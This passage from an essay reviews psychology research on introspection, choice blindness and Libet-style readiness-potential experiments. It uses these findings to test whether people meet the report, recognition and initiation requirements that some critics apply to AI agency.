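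People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which of the shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Experts had greatly underestimated how well the participants knew what mattered to them. The researchers described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts' prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right, so they had a realistic idea of how well people know their own method.

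Morris and colleagues also repeated the observer comparison, this time giving the observers a much better chance. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and received a bonus for correctly describing that person's weights and shortcuts. The participants had no such bonus but still did better. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for participants and about 0.63 for observers, and for films it was 0.57 and about 0.32. Participants were also more likely to identify their shortcuts correctly, although by a smaller margin.

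By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, then, people have some awareness of why they make their choices. It is less certain that this awareness comes from introspection, because a participant might simply know from past experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in traits such as age and background. The report requirement does not specify how people must know the cause, so it hardly matters here which explanation is right.

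Behind these averages, individual participants ranged from almost perfectly accurate to worse than chance. The researchers found nothing that reliably predicted how accurate a person would be, not even people's own ratings of how much insight they have into themselves.

### Which causes people report well

Morris and colleagues presented every attribute in a labelled table and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They acknowledge that these conditions were very favourable. People choosing a real home rarely see its attributes listed in a table, and they may find an influence harder to notice when nobody has named it. The researchers also asked only about influences that a person could sensibly give as a reason. For example, they shuffled the order of the two homes on the screen but did not ask participants whether that order had affected them.

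Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked about influences of the other sort. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words, and those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said something like "My mother uses Tide".

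Similarly, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help somebody in distress when there are more bystanders. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants kept denying that the other people had made any difference.

People can also report influences that did not exist. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson had also expected the noise to matter, and they admit that their predictions were generally no better than their participants' reports.

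These experiments show fairly consistently that people are good at reporting the considerations they consciously compared, and often how much each one counted. They are probably also good at reporting what they were trying to do, which even Nisbett and Wilson allowed. They also do well when they have been taught what ought to count. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, could say at least roughly how much weight they gave different test scores or financial figures, although Nisbett and Wilson suspected they were only remembering what their teachers had told them.

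People are much worse at reporting influences that do not look like reasons, such as the order in which they saw things, a word they had recently learned, the number of people in the room, or what gave them an idea. Their knowledge of how they combined several considerations into one choice falls somewhere in between.

This suggests that the manager is probably right that she cares about experience, and she might be able to say how much it counts relative to a good reference. She would probably not notice that the order of the names had determined her choice between Moreno and Shaw. People therefore often meet the report requirement for causes like the weight they give to experience but fail it for causes like the order of names, and a critic who applies the requirement to AI should say which kind he means. Researchers have since given language models a version of the test with weighted attributes,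 so the comparison doesn't have to rest only on the failures.

We can't tell from these experiments how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, while the task Morris and colleagues designed may have made it unusually easy to be right. The rate for everyday choices presumably lies somewhere in the very wide range between their results.

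## Do people notice when their choice has been swapped?

Psychologists test the recognition requirement in people by secretly swapping what they chose and seeing whether they object. When a group led from Lund University in Sweden did this with photographs of faces, most people accepted the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The group called this choice blindness. It is the closest human parallel to a language model defending an answer that someone has edited into its conversation. In December 2025, however, a group in Tübingen reported that many people notice the swap but don't mention it.

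### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of facial attractiveness. The experimenter held up 15 pairs of cards with photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter laid the cards face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

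For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, and it showed the other face in the pair. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. So about two seconds after the faces had gone out of sight, the participant picked up the card with the face he or she had rejected.

The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. They counted any sign that a participant had noticed, including a remark that something had gone wrong, and found such signs for only 46 swaps, or 13%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Even those who had unlimited time and saw fairly dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

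Some of the explanations people gave could not have been true of their original choice. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he had picked her for her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many would have suited almost any face. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people really had chosen.

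The researchers also interviewed everybody afterwards. They began with vague questions, such as what people thought of the experiment, and ended by describing the swaps and asking whether anyone had noticed something like that. Those who said yes could then pick out the pictures they suspected. Including these, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Before learning what had happened, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap. Many were surprised to learn the truth, and some did not believe it at first, which is hard to explain if they had only kept quiet out of politeness.

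### From faces to opinions

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Each participant saw five swaps and typed reasons for their choices. Participants objected to 27 of the 160 swaps (16.9%), which is close to the original result.

But the number of people who reported noticing a swap depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Twelve people objected to at least one swap at the time. When a form later asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to 75% of participants. The researchers then told participants that only one of two groups had seen swapped faces, and 81% said they were in that group. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these people may have been guessing. Seven of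 the 12 who had objected to a swap let a later one pass, and it is unclear whether they missed it or noticed but didn't bother to mention it.

The results for opinions are more surprising than those for faces, since few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues gave 118 people a political survey, then asked them to explain some of their answers, including three that the researchers had reversed. Participants corrected just over half of the reversed answers. Researchers at Lund have done the same with moral questions, and some people justified views they had not held.

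People notice more swaps when the subject is their own conduct. When another group of researchers altered participants' reports of things like cheating on tests or stealing kitchen utensils, participants caught about 85% of the changes. People are also more likely to catch a reversed answer when they feel strongly about the issue. This suggests that the original 13% is a poor guide to how often people would notice swaps in choices that matter to them.

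### Noticing without saying so

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that these experiments measured people's willingness to speak up. Participants aren't told to report mistakes, and to object they must either accuse the experimenter of a trick or suggest that the photograph changed while it was being handed to them. Grassi and colleagues therefore looked for covert detection, which means noticing the swap without saying so.

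In their first experiment, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer screen and chose the one they found more beautiful in each pair. After a short pause, one picture reappeared for five seconds, and on some trials participants then explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these trials, it was the picture they had rejected. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, told them about the swaps, and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

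The second experiment was similar, but used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as many earlier studies had, and involved 23 people.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Reported at once or marked afterwards | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Unreported swaps marked afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |
| Unswapped pairs marked by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

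(The counts of unreported swaps leave out a few where the participant's remarks were ambiguous.)

With the colour photographs, people marked 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and they rarely marked unswapped pairs. Ten participants had objected to none of the eight swaps, but they marked between six and seven on average, about as many as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant looked surprised by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for choosing the pictures. Most people who had objected to only some of the swaps said they had at first suspected a computer fault or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

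The pupil measurements fit this account. In the first experiment, participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after a trial without one, and Grassi and colleagues found no difference in pupil widening between swaps that people reported and swaps they didn't. From pupil size alone, they could tell the two kinds of trial apart 65.5% of the time, but they couldn't predict whether someone would report a swap.

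The evidence from faces is weaker. People marked only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, though this was well above the 9% of unswapped pairs they marked by mistake. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and people failed to mark nearly half of the swaps they had pointed out during the experiment. Failing to mark a swap on the sheet therefore does not show that they missed it at the time.

Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they did not report, including those they did not mark later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or the pupil may respond to a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Grassi and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely because nearly everybody said afterwards that they had noticed swaps. But a person can notice some swaps and miss others, so these answers don't show whether participants noticed the ones they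 didn't report.

### How far the Tübingen results go

Both groups were small, and some comparisons rest on very few trials. In the first experiment, for example, the pupil data for swaps that people neither reported nor marked come from 16 trials by 11 people.

Eight swaps is also a lot for one person, and participants became more likely to object as the experiment went on. In the first experiment, only ten of the 41 participants (24%) objected to the first swap, which is much closer to the Lund result than the overall 56% is. But 31 people marked this first swap afterwards.

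A more serious problem is that participants filled in the sheet after learning about the swaps. Someone might look at a pair, remember explaining why she liked the picture of a bridge, and realise that she would never have preferred it to the other one. She would then mark the pair correctly without having noticed the swap at the time. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and can partly answer it for the colour photographs. Of the 34 people whose replies they recorded, 30 had mentioned the changes before hearing about them, so those 30 must have noticed at least some of the swaps. For the faces, only 11 of 20 had mentioned the changes beforehand, although all 22 who answered the later question claimed to have noticed.

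Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive. That seems fair for the colour photographs but too strong for the faces, the material choice blindness researchers have used most often. Their estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of all unreported swaps averages two very different results.

Their experiments also can't show how many people noticed the card trick in 2005. A participant at a computer can easily blame a swapped choice on a wrong key press or a software fault, but there is no such everyday explanation for being handed the wrong card. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for staying silent may differ between the two settings, though they expect that in both, some people notice the swap and don't say so.

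### Evidence that people really miss swaps

Telling people to look for swaps removes their reasons for staying silent. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and half of them received this instruction. That half still missed 24% of the swaps, which is hard to explain by politeness. People who had no warning missed 58%. The instruction may have both made people feel free to object and made them pay closer attention, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure how many swaps people notice without reporting.

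Memory tests also provide some evidence that people really do fail to notice swaps. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, had 37 people choose between faces and later asked whether a face from each pair was the one they had originally chosen. Participants answered correctly 72.6% of the time after swaps they had caught, but only 43.6% of the time after swaps they had accepted, when guessing would give about 50%. They would probably have done better if they had noticed most of the accepted swaps without saying so. They recognised the faces themselves about equally well in both cases, so they had not simply failed to look at them.

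Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, got a different result with ratings. Their 88 participants rated how sympathetic women looked on a ten-point scale, and the computer then changed three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants caught 40.5% of the changes. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they gave the false rating as their own only 2.7% of the time, and 84.5% of their answers were within one point of the original. They did not do reliably worse on changes they had not caught. Accepting a false rating had evidently not erased their opinion of the face, although some may have judged the face again instead of remembering their rating.

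Researchers disagree about the physical evidence as well. Grassi and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2023, in which people's pupils widened even after swaps they accepted. Vogel describes the same study as finding very little difference between accepted swaps and trials without a swap, and takes it as evidence against covert detection. Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people during a similar task. Areas associated with prediction and reward monitoring became more active when people caught a swap, but no area did when they missed one. The scans aren't decisive either, because a scanner could fail to pick up a weak response.

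### Trust in the experimenter

Whether people object also depends on how much they trust the person running the experiment. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash halfway through a face experiment with 77 students. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted self-assured with some students and told others that he lacked the skills for this kind of error. A control group had no crash.

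Before the crash, between 11% and 15% of each group reported the swap. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In a second experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant and talked about the laboratory's reputation in the waiting room. A quarter of those who heard bad things about the laboratory reported the first swap, and none of those who heard good things did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, used only a welcome message that made the research team seem more or less experienced. The message had a smaller effect, again limited to the first swap.

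Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a sense of error, that people report it only if it is strong enough, and that trust in the experimenter raises how strong it must be. In the second and third experiments, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened. This fits with doubt making them more willing to object, and not just better at noticing swaps.

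This could mean that people notice swaps but find it awkward to correct a competent-looking researcher, or that they sense a mismatch and conclude that they must have misremembered. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, favour something like the second explanation, in which people trust the picture in front of them over their own sense that it is wrong. Marchant and colleagues think their results mainly reflect how likely people thought errors were, but they can't rule out an effect on how hard it felt to report one.

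### What silence means for the parity argument

Somebody who notices a swap and plays along has met the recognition requirement, because she can tell which choice was hers even if she does not say so. She is also not confabulating when she praises the other picture, because she knows that she did not choose it. Eight of the ten people in Tübingen who never objected said that they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. If they noticed the swaps at the time, their cases do not support the parity argument, because they only failed to report what they had noticed.

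Other people may have changed their minds. Several participants in Tübingen said the two photographs were very similar, and one called the decision "50:50". Someone who would be happy with either picture can accept the swap and give accurate reasons for her new preference. She is mistaken only if she believes she preferred that picture all along.

People who sense a mismatch but blame their own memory come closer to a real failure of recognition, since they end up with a false belief about what they chose. Their mistake is often reasonable, because hardly anybody has seen a photograph change while being passed across a table. A diner who gets the wrong dish, by contrast, usually trusts her memory because waiters do mix up orders.

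Some people do seem to miss the swap altogether, since participants missed some swaps even when looking for them. They had still chosen a face on purpose, so these cases count against requiring people to recognise every choice they make. The cases do little to counter Keshet's demand for a general capacity, because the same participants caught 76% of the swaps. The older experiments found much higher failure rates, but those rates are weaker evidence that people generally fail, because participants could notice a swap without reporting it.

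### A swap comes after the choice

A person compares the faces and points to one before the experimenter slides the wrong card across the table, so even completely missing the swap doesn't show what made her choose. Suppose she pointed to the woman on the left because she liked her smile, but then says she chose the woman on the right for her earrings. She is wrong about both her choice and her reason, but liking the smile still caused her to point, and may have done so in an ordinary way. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, by contrast, the position of the stockings could influence shoppers because the stockings were already in place when they chose.

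Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people invent their explanations even when nobody has swapped anything, since people explained swapped and unswapped choices in much the same way. But true and false explanations can sound equally confident, and the researchers couldn't check explanations of real choices the way they could check explanations of swapped ones. If people did invent all of these explanations, that would be a problem for the report requirement, but it would not show that they had chosen for no reason. Vogel points out that when nobody interferes, people who see the same pairs again mostly make the same choices, so something fairly stable seems to guide them.

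However, people who accept a swapped face become more likely to choose that face when they see the pair again. In Singapore, swaps also reduced the difference between how attractive participants found the face they had chosen and the one they had rejected, although this effect had disappeared about two weeks later. Someone who picks a face the second time because she wrongly believes she preferred it before is acting on a false belief. People often do this, for instance when they carry an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast, and the belief can still cause the action in the right way.

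## Does the brain decide before the person does?

The initiation requirement is that a conscious intention starts the behaviour, so unlike the tests with swapped photographs, it concerns what happens before a choice. The usual evidence that people fail it is an experiment that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues published in 1983.

### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch a spot of light circle a small screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast clock hand. After the first full turn, the students could flick the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any time. In most sessions, the researchers also asked them to let the urge to move appear on its own, without planning when to move. A few seconds after each movement, the students recalled where the spot had been when they first became aware of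 wanting to move.

Electrodes on the forearm detected the start of each movement, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas. This signal is very hard to see before a single movement, so the researchers lined up the recordings of 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

Six students took part, but one student's recordings were too poor to use, so the results come from five. When students reported no planning, the readiness potential began on average about 535 milliseconds before the movement, and they reported wanting to move about 190 milliseconds before it. The brain activity therefore began nearly 350 milliseconds before the reported time of wanting to move. When they had planned some of the movements, this gap was about 800 milliseconds.

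To check the clock reports, the researchers also asked students to report when they felt a faint electrical pulse on the back of the hand. The students' reports were about 50 milliseconds too early on average, so the wish to move may have come only 150 milliseconds before the movement, which would make the brain's head start longer.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a freely voluntary act unconsciously. Libet thought people might still be able to veto the movement in the last fraction of a second. Others went further, including the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who built on the experiment to argue that free will does not exist. If they are right, the initiation requirement excludes even movements that people make whenever they like, and a critic can hardly hold AI systems to it.

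This inference assumes that the start of the readiness potential marks a decision, and that the clock reports show when the person becomes conscious of it. There are good reasons to doubt both.

### Predicting which hand

In 2008, Soon and colleagues seemed to find a much longer gap between the first predictive brain activity and the decision. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Participants lay in a brain scanner and chose freely between moving the left and the right hand. Letters changed on a screen every half second, and participants later said which letter they had seen when they made up their minds. On average, they felt they had decided about one second before moving. Yet about seven seconds ahead, activity in two brain regions indicated which hand they would choose. The scanner's signal lags behind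 the brain, so the true figure may be about ten seconds.

However, these predictions were only slightly better than chance, which is 50% for a choice between two hands. The brain may have made a firm decision that the scanner could barely detect, or the scanner may have detected a slight leaning towards one hand, which participants often did not follow. If somebody leans towards the fish for ten minutes and then orders the steak, we would not say she had decided on the fish. The same question arises when researchers can read a language model's answer from its internal activity before the model has written out any reasoning.

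### How noise can produce a readiness potential

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) showed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that a readiness potential could appear without any early decision. They started from a standard model of how people make choices based on evidence, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, in which neural activity builds up as evidence comes in and the person responds once it reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move and were told not to look for any. Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain still uses the same mechanism in this case, but that the input is mostly its own random background activity.

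Their model follows a single quantity, *x*, which is the level of activity that could lead to the movement. It starts at zero, and in each small step of time, Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The terms have the following meanings and values:

- **I** is the urgency, a weak and constant push towards moving. It exists because participants know that they are supposed to move before long. Its value is 0.11.
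- **k** is the leak, which makes activity drain away faster the higher it gets. Its value is 0.5.
- **ξ** is the noise, a new random number at every step, as likely to be negative as positive.
- **c** sets the size of the noise. Its value is 0.1.

The time step is a thousandth of a second, and the movement begins when *x* first reaches a threshold of 0.298.

Without the noise, *x* would rise until the leak, kx, equalled the push, I. It would therefore settle at I/k, which is 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so a participant with no noise in her brain would never move. Above 0.22 the leak is stronger than the push, and only noise can carry the activity across the remaining 0.078.

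With these values, activity typically strays about 0.1 from its resting level (the standard deviation is c/√(2k)), which is more than the gap between that level and the threshold. Activity therefore crosses the threshold eventually, usually within about 20 seconds, but nothing in the model determines the exact moment in advance.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people and chose the values of urgency, leak and threshold that best matched how long participants waited before moving. They then lined up their simulated trials at the threshold crossing and averaged the activity leading up to it, as researchers do with real recordings. The average was a slow ramp that closely matched the early part of the real readiness potential (r² = 0.96), although they had not used the potential's shape to choose the values.

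The ramp comes from the way researchers select the data. Every trial in the average ends with activity at 0.298. Because activity changes gradually, it must also have been fairly high just before that. Several seconds earlier it could have been almost anywhere in its usual range, so the average at that point is closer to 0.22.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that activity fluctuates without ever setting off a movement, and we pick out the moments when it is at 0.298. Its average level t seconds earlier is 0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5t), which gives 0.231 four seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. In the full model the final rise is steeper, because a trial ends when activity first crosses the threshold, so activity must have been below it until then.

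Similarly, if we averaged a river's level over the days before each flood, we would see a smooth rise. But the river may often have risen nearly as far and then fallen again, and our average would leave out those rises.

On this account, the decision to move is the threshold crossing, which Schurger and colleagues place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before the press. If the model is right, the brain had not yet decided anything when the readiness potential began, so the gap Libet inferred between the brain's decision and the conscious urge largely disappears.

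The model also led to a new prediction that if activity drifts up and down all the time, people should react faster to a signal that happens to come when it is near the threshold. Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting 13 of the participants with clicks at random times and asking them to press the button as soon as they heard one. In the fastest third of responses, brain activity was already drifting in the same direction as the readiness potential before the click, though nobody could have known it was coming. This is hard to explain if such a drift is always preparation for one particular movement. Still, Schurger and colleagues say that the readiness potential *could* reflect random fluctuations, and that they haven't proved it does.

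### Adding trials without a movement

Researchers had usually analysed only recordings that ended in a movement, so they could not tell from those recordings whether the same brain activity also occurred when no movement followed. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compared recordings with and without movement. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. On some trials they pressed a button to move on whenever they liked, and on others the slide changed by itself after a similar wait. They knew from a word on the screen which kind of trial was coming. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to distinguish the two kinds of trial using half a second of brain activity at a time.

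In the averaged recordings, the familiar build-up began between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds before the button press, depending on how the researchers measured its start. But the classifier stayed near chance until about 0.1 seconds before the press and then improved abruptly. Just after the press, it ranked a randomly chosen button trial above a randomly chosen automatic one 87% of the time.

The researchers also tried an older method, which compares activity just before a movement with activity earlier in the same trial. The classifier then seemed to predict button presses one or two seconds sooner, but it got similar results from simulated noise that contained nothing to predict. This casts doubt on some of the most impressive evidence for early decisions. For example, one study of epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains used the older kind of comparison. Activity in groups of neurons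 seemed to predict the patients' decision to move with over 80% accuracy half a second before the moment they said they felt the urge.

The journal *eLife* published this preprint alongside its reviews, and the researchers have not revised it in response. The reviewers liked the control condition but had doubts about the conclusion:

- With only 15 participants, failing to find an early difference is not good evidence that there was none. The classifier did slightly better than chance before the last 0.1 seconds, and any early signal would probably be much weaker than the one at the movement itself.
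- Each result uses the preceding half second of activity. The result for 0.1 seconds before the press therefore draws on activity from as early as 0.6 seconds before it.
- The experiment compares moving with not moving, which is different from comparing intending with not intending.

The third criticism seems especially important. Participants knew throughout the button trials that they would press the button soon, and throughout the automatic trials that they would not. Yet the classifier could hardly distinguish these states until the last moment. It evidently missed an intention that participants almost certainly had, so it could have missed an early decision too. The preprint is good evidence that a readiness potential doesn't reliably predict a movement, but weaker evidence that nobody had decided to move.

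### When do people become aware of an intention?

The other half of Libet's comparison, the reported time of wanting to move, also has problems. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 804 participants. Only six of those studies, with 53 participants in total, measured the interval that matters most, from the start of the brain activity to the reported intention.

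| | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins | 535 ms before movement | 698 ms before movement |
| Reported intention | 204 ms before movement | 122 ms before movement |
| Reported awareness of moving | 86 ms before movement | 13 ms after movement |
| From brain activity to reported intention | 343 ms | 479 ms |

(Libet's figures for brain activity come from the unplanned movements. The pooled figures don't add up exactly because different studies contributed to each.)

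The 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure of 479 milliseconds runs from 344 to 614, so Libet's order of events seems to hold up. But Braun and colleagues estimate that the true gap in a similar new study could be from 116 to 842 milliseconds. The pooled figure rests on very little data for a finding that so many philosophers and psychologists have relied on.

Repeating the measurement also doesn't help if the clock reports are wrong, and Triggiani and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that they often are. In one experiment, people pressed a button without feeling it click, and a beep signalled the press. When the researchers delayed the beep by up to 60 milliseconds, participants reported a later intention. The beep came after the movement, so they must have partly inferred the time of their intention from what happened afterwards. In another experiment, very hypnotisable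 people reported that their intention came about 20 milliseconds *after* the movement. This looks similar to the inference that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain their choices.

Researchers can also interrupt people and ask what they are intending at that moment. *Action fluency and conscious intention* reports an experiment that did this while people were typing words. The results suggest that people became aware of intending to type the next word about 1.3 seconds before typing it. In an earlier experiment, people had to cancel a movement if they heard a tone after thinking of it. Their first thought of moving came an estimated 1.4 seconds before the movement. Both times are far earlier than the clock reports. But in the tone experiment the readiness potential began about 2.2 seconds before the movement, so it still preceded awareness, as Libet found.

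In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people to test whether the early build-up, called the readiness potential, is related to awareness. Contrary to earlier reports, they found no relation between the readiness potential before an interruption and whether people said they had been preparing to move. People's answers were instead related to a weakening, shortly before the interruption, of a brain rhythm over the motor area opposite the moving hand. Gavenas and colleagues conclude that people may be able to notice the readiness potential when a task requires it, but that it does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

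*Tuning into the brain* (2025), a combined analysis of five earlier experiments, suggests that people may draw partly on the readiness potential when they report an intention, and that in some experiments it may even prompt the report. If so, Libet's instructions may have helped to create the experience he wanted to time, by making people watch for a fluctuation they would normally ignore.

Schurger helped write the accumulator paper, *Probing for intentions* and the review by Triggiani and colleagues, so the case against the brain deciding early doesn't come from entirely separate groups. But the evidence that people misjudge when their intentions occur comes from many laboratories and doesn't depend on his model.

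### Urges and intentions

Alfred Mele, another author of that review, has a reply that would work even if Libet's timings were perfectly accurate. Libet's participants reported when they first felt something that the researchers described variously as wanting, an urge, an intention or a decision. Mele thinks these are different things.

Suppose a man wants to go to two parties tomorrow night, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. He does not intend to go to either until he makes up his mind. For Mele, an intention is a state whose function is to get a plan carried out, while a want only helps to produce an intention. The brain activity half a second before a movement may therefore be an urge, or a kind of preparation that often leads to an intention a few hundred milliseconds later and sometimes to nothing.

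Mele also distinguishes intending to do something now from intending to do it later. Libet's students had agreed, presumably consciously, to flick their wrists at some point in each trial. That intention came before any of the readiness potentials, and the experiment left open only when they would carry it out.

Finally, Mele denies that an intention has to be conscious to cause an action. A woman who arrives at her office in the morning unlocks the door because she intends to, but she needn't notice this intention, and she has nothing to decide. Davidson's driver, who signals a turn on noticing the corner, is a similar case. On the causal theory, the intention only has to cause the movement in the right way.

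So even if a student in Libet's experiment formed an intention half a second before she became aware of it, the intention was still hers. Saying that her brain decided before she did is misleading, because it assumes that nothing counts as her decision until she is aware of it. That assumption is very close to the initiation requirement itself, so the claim can't support the requirement.

### Choices that matter

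Libet's task is also an odd example of a decision, because nobody has a reason to flick a wrist now instead of a second later. Triggiani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maoz and colleagues that compared arbitrary choices like this with deliberate ones, where people have reasons to prefer one option. The two seemed to involve different brain processes, and the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. We might therefore learn little about how people choose a career or decide whether to keep a promise, even from a firm result about wrist movements.

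Moreno's and Shaw's files were equally good, so the manager's choice between them is more like the wrist movements in Libet's experiments than it seems. If one of them had been a beginner, Libet's results would be a poor guide to what happened in the manager's brain.

### Do people fail the requirement?

Whether people pass this test depends on how strict it is. If every action must start with a conscious intention to do it at that very moment, people often fail. They open doors, turn on lights and change gear while thinking about something else. In Libet's own experiment, three of the five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had noticed no urge or intention beforehand. Libet still counted these movements as voluntary, which seems reasonable, since the students were doing what they had agreed to do.

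Under a looser version of the requirement, an agent's behaviour need only be traceable to some earlier conscious intention, such as the intention to take part in an experiment or go to the office. People meet this version much more often, and Libet's experiments do not show them failing it. The parity argument therefore works against the strict version, but mainly because of everyday habits.

Failing the strict version would not make the causal chain deviant either. Keil's climber meets the requirement, because he consciously intends to let go before he loses control of his hands, but he doesn't let go intentionally. The surprised students fail it, because they noticed no intention beforehand, but they still acted.

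In Schurger's model, random noise sets off the movement in combination with the urgency, which is there because the participant is trying to do what the researchers asked. The role of noise therefore doesn't by itself mean that she is no more in charge of her wrist than the climber is of his hands. If we set the urgency to zero and keep the other values, activity hovers around zero instead of 0.22. The threshold is then about three typical fluctuations away instead of less than one, and the movement would happen far less often.

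Her movement therefore depends on what she intends. If she had agreed to use her left hand or to sit still, she would have done that instead, and she can usually stop herself until a fraction of a second before she moves. The climber's hands did not respond to his reasons in this way. The participant had also agreed to let the urge come by itself, so a chance trigger fits her plan. The noise may explain why she moved after 8.2 seconds rather than 8.7, but she had no reason to prefer either.

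## If people misjudge why they acted, was the action caused in the wrong way?

The participant who flicks her wrist after 8.2 seconds can't say why she didn't wait until 8.7, and nobody holds that against her. People who confabulate seem worse off, because the reason they give is false. One could build a bolder parity argument on their mistakes, namely that people's reasons often fail to cause their behaviour in the right way, but we still call it action, so we should be just as lenient with AI systems.

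This argument works only if a false explanation of an action implies that a deviant causal chain produced it, and the causal theory does not imply that. Davidson's definition of a reason, which Di Nucci quotes, does not require the agent to know which attitude moved her. And the climber's slip would not be an action even if the climber explained it correctly.

Some people who confabulate have not acted. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, discusses Gazzaniga's example of jumping back from a snake before he is conscious of seeing it. If asked why, Gazzaniga would say he jumped because he thought he saw a snake, and he counts this answer as confabulation. Sandis replies that Gazzaniga probably did not jump for a reason at all. But the jump would have been just as automatic if Gazzaniga had correctly called it a reflex.

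When someone explains their behaviour falsely, we still have to ask what produced it. The agent may have acted for one reason and named another. Something that is not a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings, may have influenced the choice. Or the agent may have had no reason to prefer either option and picked one anyway.

### Acting for one reason and naming another

Suppose a man phones his sister and sincerely believes he is calling to ask about her health. In fact, he is hoping she will lend him money. He would not have called if his salary had arrived that morning, and when she mentions that she has lost her job, he soon finds a reason to hang up. His wish for money led him to dial her number and steer the conversation, much as it would have if he had been honest with himself. On the causal theory, he acted intentionally and for a reason he failed to recognise.

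Such cases are hard to document because researchers must know the person's real reason. The study by Morris and colleagues probably contains some, since a few participants were less accurate than chance at describing what mattered to them. One of them may have chosen homes for their size while believing she cared about the kitchen.

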